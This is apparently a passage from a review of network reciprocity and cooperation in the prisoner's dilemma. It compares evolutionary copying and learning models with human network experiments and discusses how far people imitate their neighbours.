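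The choice of game also matters, especially for calculators. For example, when T is 1.2 and K is 0.1, a calculator on the square lattice with only defecting neighbours cooperates half of the time in the weak dilemma. In the matching donation game, it would lose 0.2 to each neighbour by cooperating, or 0.8 in total, so it cooperates about three times in 10,000. Hou and colleagues use the donation game, so their agents who judge a trial by its immediate result almost always end up defecting. The benefit that Amaral and Javarone found from calculators above T = 1 would also mostly disappear in the donation game.

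In some models, a mixture of copying and agents' own trials supports more cooperation than either does alone. In these models, some agents respond to what their neighbours do, and other agents adjust to that response. A Q-learner finds out that defecting leads others to defect against it only if its neighbours copy or retaliate, and an agent trying out cooperation discovers its value only if its neighbours have time to follow. Without copying or reciprocity around them, such agents have no reason to cooperate. This suggests that an intermediate share of imitation is best for cooperators when the other agents learn from consequences over several rounds. If the other agents choose at random or look only at the next payoff, there is no such advantage.

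The evidence for this is still narrow. Sheng and colleagues combined learning with payoff-blind copying, and payoffs only slightly influence the copiers in Hou and colleagues' model. Neither study shows what happens when learners interact with agents who always copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. Such agents would copy a successful defector more readily than a cooperator. A learner who defects could therefore be copied for its high payoff, so that its neighbours defect too, or could profit for longer while its neighbours copy someone else. According to Sheng and colleagues, Han and colleagues combined social learning with a simpler form of reinforcement learning and found more cooperation only for some parameter values.

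## Laboratory experiments: does a network help people cooperate

In most of the models, a network can protect cooperators under some conditions. To test this with people, researchers link volunteers by computer into a network and have them play a prisoner's dilemma for money over many rounds. The experimenters set the payoffs, the links and what each player sees. They do not set a "probability of imitation", in any sense of the term, because players are free to copy a neighbour, calculate, retaliate or guess.

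Most of these experiments compare two conditions. In one, players keep the same neighbours throughout. In the control, the program moves everyone to a random new position before each round, so clusters of cooperators cannot last. If a network helps people cooperate, cooperation should hold up better when neighbours stay the same. Unless stated otherwise, each player makes one choice per round, which applies to all neighbours.

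### School pupils on two networks

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) describes what was then the largest experiment of this kind. On 20 December 2011, 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 played from the computer rooms of 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a square lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, and most had only a few.

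The game was a weak prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other outcome paid 0, so T was 10/7 (about 1.43). Players chose between two colours, and the instructions never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma. After each round they saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. The program rescaled those earnings to the player's own number of neighbours so that nobody could tell who was a hub. If a player took longer than 20 seconds, the computer repeated the player's last choice nine times in ten and switched it otherwise. The computer made about 10% of all choices, so only about 1% were switched this way.

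The pupils first played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 control rounds with new neighbours each time. With fixed neighbours, cooperation began at around 60%, fell quickly to about 40%, then slowly to about 30%. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical. In the control, cooperation was already low in the first round. Hubs did not cooperate significantly more or less than other players, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

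Averages from a later analysis fit this account. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used the pupils' data as a benchmark for language models and give the share of cooperative choices over all rounds:

| Network | Fixed neighbours | New neighbours each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% |
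| 2 to 16 neighbours | 40.5% | 32.2% |

The averages for fixed neighbours are higher than 30% because they include the cooperative early rounds. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reports that cooperation settled a little higher, at about 35%.

Cooperation was thus about eight percentage points higher with fixed neighbours than in the control. This difference is hard to attribute to the network because the control always came second. The pupils defected more and more during the first part, and by its end they cooperated about as often as they later did in the control. The order of the two parts could explain the whole difference.

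Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also report that individual cooperation rates on the two networks are statistically indistinguishable, but their test does not establish this. According to the supplement, the largest value in the lattice sample was 0.0976, which is 61/625. The test therefore compared the heights of histogram bars, fewer than 30 per network, rather than the cooperation rates of 1,229 pupils. The averages in the table differ by 3.7 points, which would be about four standard errors if the pupils had chosen independently. Because neighbours react to each other, the true uncertainty is larger. The researchers attribute this difference in averages to a slightly higher starting level on the network with hubs. The difference is far smaller than the advantage that simulations had predicted for networks with hubs.

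### Rings with two, four or six neighbours

Vilone and colleagues wrote in 2014 that experiments had settled the debate, and that networks do not raise cooperation significantly above the level in a well-mixed population. Rand, Nowak and colleagues reopened the debate the same year in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, arguing that most of these experiments had tested conditions in which the theory predicts no benefit. They relied on the rule that a network supports cooperation when the ratio of the benefit to the cost of cooperating exceeds the number of neighbors (b/c > k).

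Six of the eight earlier experiments they discuss did not meet this condition. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), for example, 24 people played a public goods game on one of five networks, and the choice of network had no significant effect on contributions. Each player had five neighbours, but the effective b/c was only 2.67. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) used the payoffs that the Aragón experiment later adopted, on a lattice with eight neighbours per player. A generalised version of the simple rule converts those payoffs to a b/c of 5.67, also too low.

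Rand and colleagues therefore varied b/c and k. Players sat on a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three people on each side. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points, so b/c was 2, 4 or 6. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and total payoffs.

In the first experiment, 109 people recruited at Yale University played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Players kept their positions in seven groups and were reshuffled every round in the other six. Cooperation did not decline significantly in the fixed groups but fell in the reshuffled ones, and in the second half of the game it was significantly higher in the fixed groups.

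In the second experiment, 1,163 workers from the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk played 15 rounds in groups of about 24, without knowing when the game would end. The researchers tested all nine combinations of b/c and k on fixed rings, and added a reshuffled control for each of the three combinations in which b/c exceeded k. Each treatment had four groups.

When b/c exceeded k, cooperation levelled off after the early rounds. When it did not, cooperation kept falling and was significantly lower by the last round than when b/c exceeded k. Cooperators formed clusters only when b/c exceeded k, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators only when b/c did not exceed k. In the reshuffled controls, cooperation fell even when b/c exceeded k.

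The threshold seems to lie at b/c = k, as in the simple rule. Groups at that value ended up with significantly less cooperation than those above it, and no more than those below. For groups of 24, however, the exact formula for regular networks gives critical ratios of 2.2, 5.5 and 11 for two, four and six neighbours, instead of 2, 4 and 6. Each of the nine combinations still falls on the same side of the threshold under both rules. But with four neighbours and a b/c of 6, a group needs more than 20 players to pass the exact threshold, and the online groups ranged from 15 to 34 players.

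Cooperation did not increase with distance above the threshold. Of the three combinations above it, the one that exceeded it most, with two neighbours and a b/c of 6, had the least cooperation in the last round. The one with four neighbours and the same b/c had the most. With only four groups per combination, this order may be due to chance.

The successful combinations have high benefits and few neighbours, and either could have produced the result without any threshold. Rand and colleagues repeated their analysis with a correction for b/c, and the difference in final cooperation remained, although the evidence became weaker (the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.047). The number of neighbours is harder to rule out as an explanation. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025), people in larger groups cooperated less even though there was no network and the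 payoffs for the main outcomes stayed the same. A player who makes one choice for six neighbours is in much the same position as a member of a group of seven. The reshuffled controls are the best evidence that something else also matters, since cooperation declined there even though players had the same b/c and the same number of neighbours.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two research teams reached opposite conclusions, but their designs differ in almost every respect:

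| | Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Rand and colleagues, Yale | Rand and colleagues, online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 1,229 school pupils | 109 people from a university pool | 1,163 online workers |
| Separate groups | 2 | 13 | 48 |
| Players per group | 625 and 604 | about 8 | about 24 |
| Network | Square lattice; network with hubs | Ring | Ring |
| Neighbours | 4; 2 to 16 | 2 | 2, 4 or 6 |
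| Gain from defecting against a cooperator | 10 instead of 7 | 60 instead of 50 | 20, 40 or 60 instead of 10, 30 or 50 |
| Gain from defecting against a defector | None | 10 | 10 |
| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 51 | 50 | 15 |
| What players saw | Neighbours' choices and rescaled payoffs | Neighbours' choices and total payoffs | Neighbours' choices and total payoffs |
| Control | The same players, afterwards | Other players | Other players |

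What players saw is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both teams showed choices and payoffs. The simple rule can't explain it on its own either. Under the generalised version, the pupils' game had a b/c of 5.67, which is higher than their number of neighbours (four on the lattice and 3.13 on average on the other network). Rand and colleagues accept that the Aragón experiment met the condition.

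They offer two other explanations. One is that the researchers ran each network only once, which gives two independent observations however many people took part. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the two networks are equivalent, but it does less to explain why cooperation declined on both. If stable cooperation were the normal outcome, both runs would have to have been unlucky. The other is that school pupils may experiment more than older players and choose less strategically. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues mention signs that some pupils played without a stable strategy or even at random, but nobody has compared pupils and adults in the same game.

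The payoffs suggest a third explanation. The ratio of 5.67 is the average benefit of cooperating, 8.5, divided by its average cost, 1.5, but both depend on what the neighbour does. Next to a defector, cooperating costs a pupil nothing and gives the neighbour 10. Next to a cooperator, it costs 3 and gives the neighbour 7, a ratio of only 2.3. The average is the right measure for weak selection, but a cluster of cooperators survives only if its members resist defecting against one another, and between cooperators the ratio is well below four. A pupil surrounded by cooperators could raise their pay by 43% by defecting, compared with only 20% for a player on one of the rings with b/c at 6.

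The copying models give different predictions for the Aragón lattice. The death-birth rule under weak selection favours cooperators at these payoffs. Under pairwise comparison, cooperators on a square lattice die out at any temptation above 1.078, and the pupils faced 1.43. The decline in cooperation on the lattice therefore agrees with pairwise comparison and contradicts the death-birth rule under weak selection.

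The network's shape and size may also matter. On a ring where each person has two neighbours, a cluster of cooperators has two ends however long it grows, so defectors can exploit at most two of its members. On a lattice, the exposed border grows with the cluster. Rand and colleagues tested only rings and left other networks for future work. Under the formula, cooperation should have been harder in their small groups, but people in a group of eight may also find it easier to influence one another.

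None of these experiments separates the possible causes. That would take changing one feature at a time, such as using the Aragón payoffs on rings of 24 players, or a donation game with a b/c of 6 on the large lattice. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* adds other possible causes, including how many people cooperate at the start and where they are in the network.

Hou and colleagues propose that experiments conflict because of how players try strategies that none of their neighbours are using. They compare the rings with a lattice experiment that Arne Traulsen and others published in 2010, in which cooperation fell below 30%. On the lattice, players whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection more often than players whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation. The reverse was true on the rings. Where b/c exceeded k, 5.1% of cooperators with all-cooperating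 neighbours defected in the next round, while 17.4% of defectors with all-defecting neighbours tried cooperating.

Hou and colleagues state that b/c exceeded k in both experiments, which would make the different outcomes hard to explain. According to Rand and colleagues, however, the 2010 lattice had a b/c of 3 and four neighbours per player, which puts b/c below k. If so, the simple rule predicts that cooperation would fail there, and the players' trials may be a response to the payoffs rather than an independent cause. Trials also varied with the payoffs in the ring experiment, where cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated defected 14.1% of the time when b/c did not exceed k, nearly three times as often as when it did.

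### Letting players choose their neighbours

A network may do more to help people cooperate if they can change it. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tested this with online workers in groups of about 20. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reused the data and describes the full design. At the start, the program linked a random 20% of all pairs. In each round, a cooperator paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. Players learned their neighbours' choices but not their payoffs. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

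Links stayed fixed in one of the four conditions, and the program reshuffled them at random every round in another. In the third, the program picked 10% of all pairs after each round, and in the fourth it picked 30%. One member of each picked pair, chosen at random, learned what the other had just done and could then make a link between them or cut an existing one without the other's consent.

Cooperation declined in the reshuffled, fixed and slowly changing networks, and stayed high only when 30% of pairs came up for review. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators, so cooperating brought a player more and better partners.

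The speeds explain much of the difference. A cooperator who wanted to leave a particular defector had to wait until the program picked that pair and gave the decision to the cooperator. The chance of this was 15% per round in the fast condition, an average wait of about 7 rounds, and 5% in the slow one, an average wait of 20. Under the 80% rule a game lasts only five rounds on average, so in the slow condition most players would never get the chance. This resembles the speed threshold in the model of Santos and colleagues. But the 2011 experiment used only two speeds above zero, so it cannot show where a threshold lies or whether cooperation would fall again at very high speeds. The games were also too short to show how long cooperation would last.

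Cooperation succeeded even though b/c was only 2 and players had more than three neighbours on average. The simple rule predicts that cooperation fails on a fixed network under these conditions, and it did. Players also could not have copied the highest earner, because they did not know what others earned.

In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) found that letting people move around a partly empty grid while playing a prisoner's dilemma had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, when the cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating defectors. Someone who moves on a grid leaves all their neighbours at once, whereas the players in 2011 could drop a single defector and keep everyone else.

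### Newer experiments and evidence from outside the laboratory

Another way to give players more control is to let them treat each neighbour differently. In most network experiments, a player who wants to punish one defector has to defect against every neighbour, including the cooperators. Kobe University (2025) reports that Ivan Romić, Danyang Jia and Zhen Wang removed this restriction in three games, each with 735 players. The games were the prisoner's dilemma; the trust game, in which one player hands over money and hopes to get some of it back; and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Being able to treat neighbours differently made people more prosocial in all three. According to the university, only about one person in seven cooperates in the long run when players have to treat all their neighbours the same way.

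This result matters for the earlier experiments, including those on both sides of the dispute over fixed networks, because they required each player to make the same choice towards all neighbours. That rule turns the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a public goods game, as Rand and colleagues acknowledge. People outside the laboratory can usually stop helping one acquaintance without abandoning the rest, so the low cooperation in Aragón may be a poor guide to friendships or business partnerships. When players can respond to each neighbour separately, a network is close to a collection of two-player games, and cooperation can last because of what happens within each pair.

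Who occupies which position may also matter. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports ultimatum games in two stages. The first stage identified people with a strong preference for fair offers. In the second, the researchers placed these people on the hubs of a network, and offers across the network became fairer. In Aragón, the program assigned pupils to positions at random, so a hub was no more likely than any other position to go to a committed cooperator. Hubs did not help there, but they might still help if committed cooperators held them. The newer result concerns fairness, though, and a prisoner's dilemma might turn out differently.

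Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. In 2012, Coren Apicella and others mapped the social ties of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and had them play a public goods game. People who gave the same amount were more likely to have a tie with each other, which is the kind of clustering that network reciprocity requires. But because the ties were mapped at only one point in time, we cannot tell whether friends had become alike or people had picked friends who were like them, or what would happen to cooperation without the clustering.

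### One threshold, several ways of choosing

The ring experiments come closest to confirming a prediction of the copying models, but they do not show that people copy successful neighbours as the models assume, because quite different ways of choosing lead to the same threshold.

In a ring where each player has two neighbours, a cooperator might pay 20 points in total to give each neighbour 60. The player at the end of a row of cooperators has one cooperating neighbour and so earns 40. The defector next to that player earns 60, and the defectors further along earn nothing.

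Under the death-birth rule, the defector at the border compares its two neighbours, a cooperator with 40 points and a defector with 0, and probably copies the cooperator. If cooperators gave each neighbour only 20 points, the cooperator at the end of the row would earn 0, no more than the defectors further along. The cooperator therefore has an advantage only when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is above 2, the number of neighbours.

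The threshold is the same if players ignore what others earn and keep cooperating as long as they don't lose money by it, because the cooperator at the end of the row makes a profit if b/c is above 2. Rand and colleagues raise the possibility that players follow this rule. It cannot fully explain how people behave in general, because cooperation declined in the Aragón game even though a cooperator there never loses money.

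Players might also cooperate because their neighbours respond to them. Suppose that when one of a player's k neighbours starts cooperating, the player's probability of cooperating rises by r/k, where r measures how strongly people respond to their neighbours. Someone who switches to cooperation then loses kc and can expect r more cooperating neighbours in the next round, worth rb. The expected gain in that round exceeds the loss if b/c > k/r. If people respond in full proportion, r is 1 and the condition is again b/c > k. This explanation doesn't depend on players copying successful neighbours or on cooperators forming clusters.

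The reshuffled controls do not rule out any of these explanations, because reshuffling breaks up clusters and also prevents neighbours from responding to each other over time. A sharper test would compare a connected network with separate closed groups, where each player has the same number of fixed partners but cooperation cannot spread beyond the group. Suri and Watts included such groups among their five networks and found no significant difference, but their b/c was below the threshold, so the simple rule predicts that none of the networks would help.

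The ring experiments also differed from the theory in their timing. Players all chose simultaneously in every round, but under weak selection the death-birth rule never favours cooperators when everyone revises at once. Either people in effect reconsidered only occasionally, or the rule predicted the right outcome without correctly describing how it came about.

The level of cooperation in a group therefore shows whether a particular network, with particular payoffs, helped people cooperate, but not which rule they followed. To identify the rule, researchers have to examine what each player did after seeing particular choices and payoffs. When Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues did this, they found that the payoffs pupils saw did not predict their next move.

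## Laboratory experiments: how far people copy their neighbours

Researchers infer how players in an experiment decided by comparing each choice, round by round, with what the player had just seen. In this section, "probability of imitation" means either the imitation share, which is the fraction of choices people make by copying a neighbour, or the noise K, which measures how loosely copying follows payoffs. Researchers cannot observe either directly, so their estimates depend on what they assume people do when they are not copying. Differences in that assumption explain much of the disagreement between studies.

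### What a choice can reveal

Players can only copy a strategy that a neighbour is already using, so a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate cannot have switched to defection by copying them. A choice that matches a neighbour's strategy is ambiguous. If a cooperator with three defecting neighbours switches to defection, the player may have copied the highest earner, followed the majority, retaliated, worked out that defecting pays more, or chosen at random.

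When a player and all the neighbours have just done the same thing, a player who switches cannot be copying, so the switching rate sets an upper limit on the share of choices that are imitation. If players switch in a quarter of such situations, the imitation share is at most 75%. If the other choices are coin tosses, half of them leave the strategy unchanged, so coin tosses must make up half of all choices and the imitation share is 50%. The switching rate sets no lower limit, because players who keep their strategy may not be copying either.

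In mixed surroundings, researchers have to assume a copying rule and count how often it predicts the next choice. With only two strategies, a coin toss agrees with any rule half the time. If a rule predicts 62% of choices, then only 24% are imitation, assuming the other 76% are coin tosses.

### Four hundred students on small lattices

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, ran an experiment to measure how people revise their strategies. They divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played on a four-by-four lattice with its opposite edges joined, so that everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds, and in the other ten the program moved everyone to a new position each round. After each round, players saw their own choice and earnings and those of each neighbour.

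Two cooperators playing each other earned 30 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. A defector playing a cooperator earned 40 cents, and the cooperator got nothing. This is a donation game with b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents, plus 10 cents per game for everyone. The benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 is well below 7, the exact critical ratio for 16 players with four neighbours each. Cooperation began at about 70% and fell at a similar pace whether or not neighbours stayed the same.

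The groups with fixed neighbours made 5,760 choices after the first round, 1,445 of them in uniform surroundings:

| Situation | Choices | Share who switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator with four cooperating neighbours | 45 | 28% (± 7) |
| Defector with four defecting neighbours | 1,400 | 25% (± 1) |

Traulsen and colleagues call this spontaneous switching and treat it like mutation in a model. People switch this way far more often than most models assume. In lattice simulations by Ichinose and colleagues, flipping strategy after only 1% of revisions cut the share of cooperators by about half.

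Spontaneous switches need not be random. A cooperator among cooperators earned €1.20 and would have earned €1.60 by defecting if the others had kept cooperating, so some of these players may have switched for the extra money. A defector among defectors gave up 40 cents by cooperating, which makes sense only as a mistake, an experiment or an invitation to others. The switching rate for cooperators is based on only about 13 switches. Hou and colleagues' explanation of why experiments conflict relies partly on this rate being higher than the rate for defectors, but the difference is less than half its standard error.

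### How strictly switching followed payoffs

For each of the other 4,315 choices, Traulsen and colleagues found the highest-paid neighbour who had played the opposite strategy. They then fitted the logistic copying formula to the chance that the player switched to that strategy. The best fit had a selection strength of 1.20 (± 0.25) per euro, which is a noise K of about 83 cents. With these values, a player would switch 62% of the time if that neighbour had earned 40 cents more than the player, and 77% of the time if the difference was €1.

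Cooperators and defectors behaved differently, so the researchers also fitted a separate curve to each. The two curves give these chances of switching:

| Neighbour's payoff minus the player's own | Cooperator switches | Defector switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −€1.00 | 36% | 14% |
| −€0.40 | 46% | 23% |
| 0 | 53% | 31% |
| +€0.40 | 59% | 40% |
| +€1.00 | 69% | 55% |

Defectors were less likely than cooperators to switch at every payoff gap. Defectors whose best cooperating neighbour had earned 40 cents less than they had switched about as often as defectors with no cooperating neighbours, so these switches are not evidence of copying.

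The estimate of K depends on the payoff units, so it must be converted for comparison with the models. In units where mutual cooperation pays 1 more than mutual defection, the students' K is about 4.2 with summed payoffs. In simulations by Szabó and colleagues, cooperators on the square lattice did best at a K of about 0.32, so the students followed payoffs much more loosely than agents at that value. But they followed payoffs more closely than agents under weak selection. In the units of the donation game, with c = 1 and averaged payoffs, the students' K is about 2, whereas Allen and colleagues tested their formulas at K = 40. Traulsen and colleagues also warn that results derived for weak selection may not apply to people.

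The temptation to defect was a bigger problem for cooperators here than noise. With mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection worth 0, the students faced a temptation of 1.5, far above the 1.078 limit for cooperators to survive under pairwise comparison on a square lattice.

### Why frequent switching hides the network

Clusters of cooperators cannot last if their members often switch for no apparent reason. If each cooperator in a two-by-two block has a 28% chance of switching in any given round, the chance that all four are still cooperating after one round is 27%, and the chance that they all keep cooperating for three rounds in a row is 2%.

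To test whether random choices explain their results, Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who copied their best-paid neighbour in some rounds and chose at random in the others. In the experiment, 38% of choices in the first round did not match copying the best-paid neighbour, and this share fell by about 4% of its value each round, to about 15% in the last. Because a random choice between two options matches copying half the time, the simulated players chose at random twice as often, 76% of the time at first and 30% at the end. Cooperation then declined as it had in the experiment, and fixed and reshuffled neighbours gave almost identical results. Without the random choices, the two conditions differed clearly.

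Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data and repeated the simulations on larger lattices. Lattice size did not matter when the simulations included random choices. Without them, clusters of cooperators formed and spread if the lattice was large enough.

*The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on the experiment, draws the more cautious conclusion that exploration prevents cooperation over time spans that experiments can reach. Players explored less as the game went on. If the decline had continued at the same rate, copying the best-paid neighbour would have failed to predict about 4% of choices by round 60. That is still several times the flipping rate that did so much damage in the simulations of Ichinose and colleagues.

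### Choices that only look like copying

In the simulations, the imitation share rises from 24% in the first rounds to 70% at the end. The reanalysis suggests that this rise reflects growing defection rather than students learning to copy. The best-paid player in a neighbourhood was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected appeared to be copying that player. Grujić and colleagues plotted the share of choices that matched the best-paid neighbour alongside the share of players who defected, and the two curves nearly coincided. Players who ignored their neighbours and increasingly defected would have produced the same rise.

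A shuffling test can separate the two explanations. The researcher keeps each player's sequence of choices but assigns the player random neighbours, which removes any real copying, and then measures how much apparent copying remains. In the students' data, about 75% of choices matched the best-paid neighbour, a small but statistically significant increase over the shuffled data.

The same test found no evidence of copying in a larger experiment. In 2010, Grujić and colleagues had 169 people play on a 13 by 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. More than 70% of choices matched the best-paid neighbour's, but shuffling the players' positions produced about as many matches. In a questionnaire afterwards, no player reported copying the best-paid neighbour. The researchers also simulated players who did copy their best-paid neighbour, using the same lattice and payoffs. Depending on the starting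 conditions, the simulations ended in almost full cooperation or none, and never in the roughly 20% cooperation observed in the experiment.

People may not know what influences them, so the questionnaires are weak evidence. But the shuffling results suggest that copying the best neighbour explains only a few choices that the general level of defection doesn't already explain.

### Showing and hiding neighbours' earnings

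A more direct test changes what players can see, because nobody can copy the highest earner without knowing who it is. In *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different neighbourhoods and information, and estimated a learning model from the choices. They conclude that naive imitation may be negligible. An earlier version, *No imitation* (Kirchkamp and Nagel, 2003), attributes behaviour mainly to reinforcement learning.

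In *Local and Group Interaction in Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Kirchkamp and Nagel found that players on a circle, who interacted only with their neighbours, cooperated less than players in groups where everyone interacted with everyone else. Copying models do not predict this result. Kirchkamp and Nagel attribute it to differences in how players learned and in how they used cooperation as a signal.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, point out a weakness in Kirchkamp and Nagel's information test. Some players saw what each neighbour had earned, while others saw only the average earnings of nearby cooperators and of nearby defectors. Both groups could therefore see which strategy was doing better, so the lack of a difference between them is weak evidence about whether people use such information.

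Grujić and Lenaerts instead hid neighbours' earnings completely from some players. They put 144 people in nine groups of 16 on the same kind of four-by-four lattice for 50 rounds. Everyone saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 players also saw their neighbours' earnings. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both conditions, and individual cooperation rates did not differ significantly between them.

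The difference appeared in when people switched. Grujić and Lenaerts fitted a logistic model to the chance of switching, and it gives roughly these values:

| Neighbours' earnings minus the player's own | Earnings hidden | Earnings shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points less | 24% | 18% |
| Equal | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points more | 35% | 44% |

Two cooperating neighbours contribute ten points in a round. Players who saw the earnings responded about 2.4 times as strongly to the gap. With payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1 more than mutual defection, the strength of their response corresponds to a K of about 3.9, close to the 4.2 of the German students.

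Players in the hidden-earnings column could not compare earnings, yet they also switched more often when their neighbours had earned more. Cooperators surrounded by defectors earn less than their neighbours, but they also have other reasons to stop cooperating, such as their own low earnings or a wish to retaliate. The response that occurs without comparing earnings makes up about two fifths of the total. An experiment that always shows earnings cannot separate this part from copying, so the K that Traulsen and colleagues estimated probably overstates how much people use their neighbours' payoffs.

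Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that people imitate more successful neighbours, but acknowledge that a large gap in earnings may provoke an emotional reaction instead. They count every decision as a separate data point, although the 144 players reacted to one another within only nine groups, so their very small p-values understate the uncertainty.

Grujić and Lenaerts chose a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5 so that it would exceed the number of neighbours, and they took the low cooperation as a reason to revise the criterion that Rand and colleagues had proposed for fixed networks. However, the exact critical ratio for 16 players with four neighbours each is 7, so their game was below the threshold.

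### Mood and neighbours

Even if most people do not copy their best-paid neighbour, they may still respond to how many neighbours cooperate. In the 2010 experiment, Grujić and colleagues calculated how often players cooperated for each number of cooperating neighbours, separating players who had just cooperated from those who had just defected. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. For players who had just defected, the number of cooperating neighbours made little difference, though they cooperated slightly less often as it rose.

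The researchers named this pattern moody conditional cooperation because a player's response depends on their "mood", meaning their own last choice. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) lists five independent experiments that show it, including one with visitors aged 17 to 87 at a fair in Barcelona.

The pattern describes an average over people who behave quite differently. The 169 players went through three parts in a row, and Grujić and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour in each:

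| Type of player | Fixed neighbours, 47 rounds | Reshuffled, 60 rounds | Fixed neighbours again, 58 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Responded to neighbours | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

Such differences could create a false impression of mood. Players who have just defected include most of the habitual defectors, who ignore their neighbours anyway, so a population of fixed types would also look unresponsive after defecting. But the pattern remained when the researchers looked only at players who responded to their neighbours.

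Players' own previous choices affected what they did more than their neighbours' choices did. In a linear model that Grujić and Lenaerts fitted to their own data, having just cooperated raised the chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour raised it by less than three. The pattern appeared whether or not players could see earnings, so it does not depend on comparing payoffs.

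Researchers disagree about what causes the pattern. In the 2010 experiment, it looked very different when the program reshuffled neighbours every round. The researchers took this as a sign of reciprocity, which is pointless when neighbours are about to change. But Grujić and colleagues found the same pattern with fixed and reshuffled neighbours in the data on the German students. Experience may explain the difference. The German students played under only one condition, whereas the 2010 players had already played with fixed neighbours and could see what the reshuffling changed.

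Grujić and others (2014) compared data from several of these experiments. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) reports that this comparison showed that players do not base their decisions on others' payoffs. The only copying rule it could not fully exclude was copying the best-paid neighbour, and only if people make the wrong choice about 30% of the time. Since the best-paid neighbour is usually a defector, following this rule is hard to tell apart from a tendency to defect.

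### Which learning process produces the pattern

Moody conditional cooperation describes what people do, but not how they came to do it. In their paper on learning dynamics, Cimini and Sánchez looked for an updating process that would lead agents to this behaviour. Each of their 1,000 agents starts with its own random version of the rule. After defecting, it cooperates with a probability that doesn't depend on its neighbours, and after cooperating, with a probability that rises with the share of cooperating neighbours. Agents play the prisoner's dilemma and then update these probabilities. An agent that copies another therefore adopts its probabilities rather than its last move.

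The temptation is 1.5 and an exploited cooperator loses 0.5, which is the German students' game in other units. Agents had about ten neighbours on a lattice, on a scale-free network, or in a population that the program rewired every round. To pass the test, a process had to produce the level of cooperation seen in experiments, stable probabilities like those measured in people, and the same result on every network. The companion paper used simpler agents, each with a single probability of cooperating, and added random networks and two real ones, built from emails at a university and from users of an encryption program. Together, the two papers give these results for this game:

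| How agents update | Do they use neighbours' payoffs? | Long-run cooperation | Does the network matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy a random neighbour, more readily if it earns more | Yes | Mostly none, but some around hubs | Yes |
| Imitation rule, or best-neighbour copying | Yes | Survives on fixed networks | Yes |
| Payoff-blind copying | No | Near the starting level | No |
| Shift towards what would have paid best last round | No | None | No |
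| Reinforcement learning with a moderate aspiration | No | About 30% | No |

Cimini and Sánchez call the imitation rule "death-birth", but their agents may also keep their own strategy. When agents copied, usually only one version of the moody rule survived each run, and that version differed from run to run. Only reinforcement learning passed the whole test, and it also led agents to probabilities compatible with those measured in people.

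In their version, each agent has an aspiration, a payoff per game that it considers satisfactory. The agent becomes more likely to repeat its last choice if the payoff was above the aspiration, and less likely if it was below. In the main simulations, the aspiration is 0.5, halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

A rough calculation for the simpler agents shows why cooperation settles near 30%. If 28% of neighbours cooperate, a cooperator loses 0.08 per game on average and a defector earns 0.42. Both payoffs are below 0.5, so cooperators become less likely to cooperate and defectors become more likely to. The cooperator's shortfall is about seven times the defector's. But defectors are 2.6 times as numerous, and the rule corrects a habitual choice more strongly, also by a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about seven, so the two changes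 roughly cancel.

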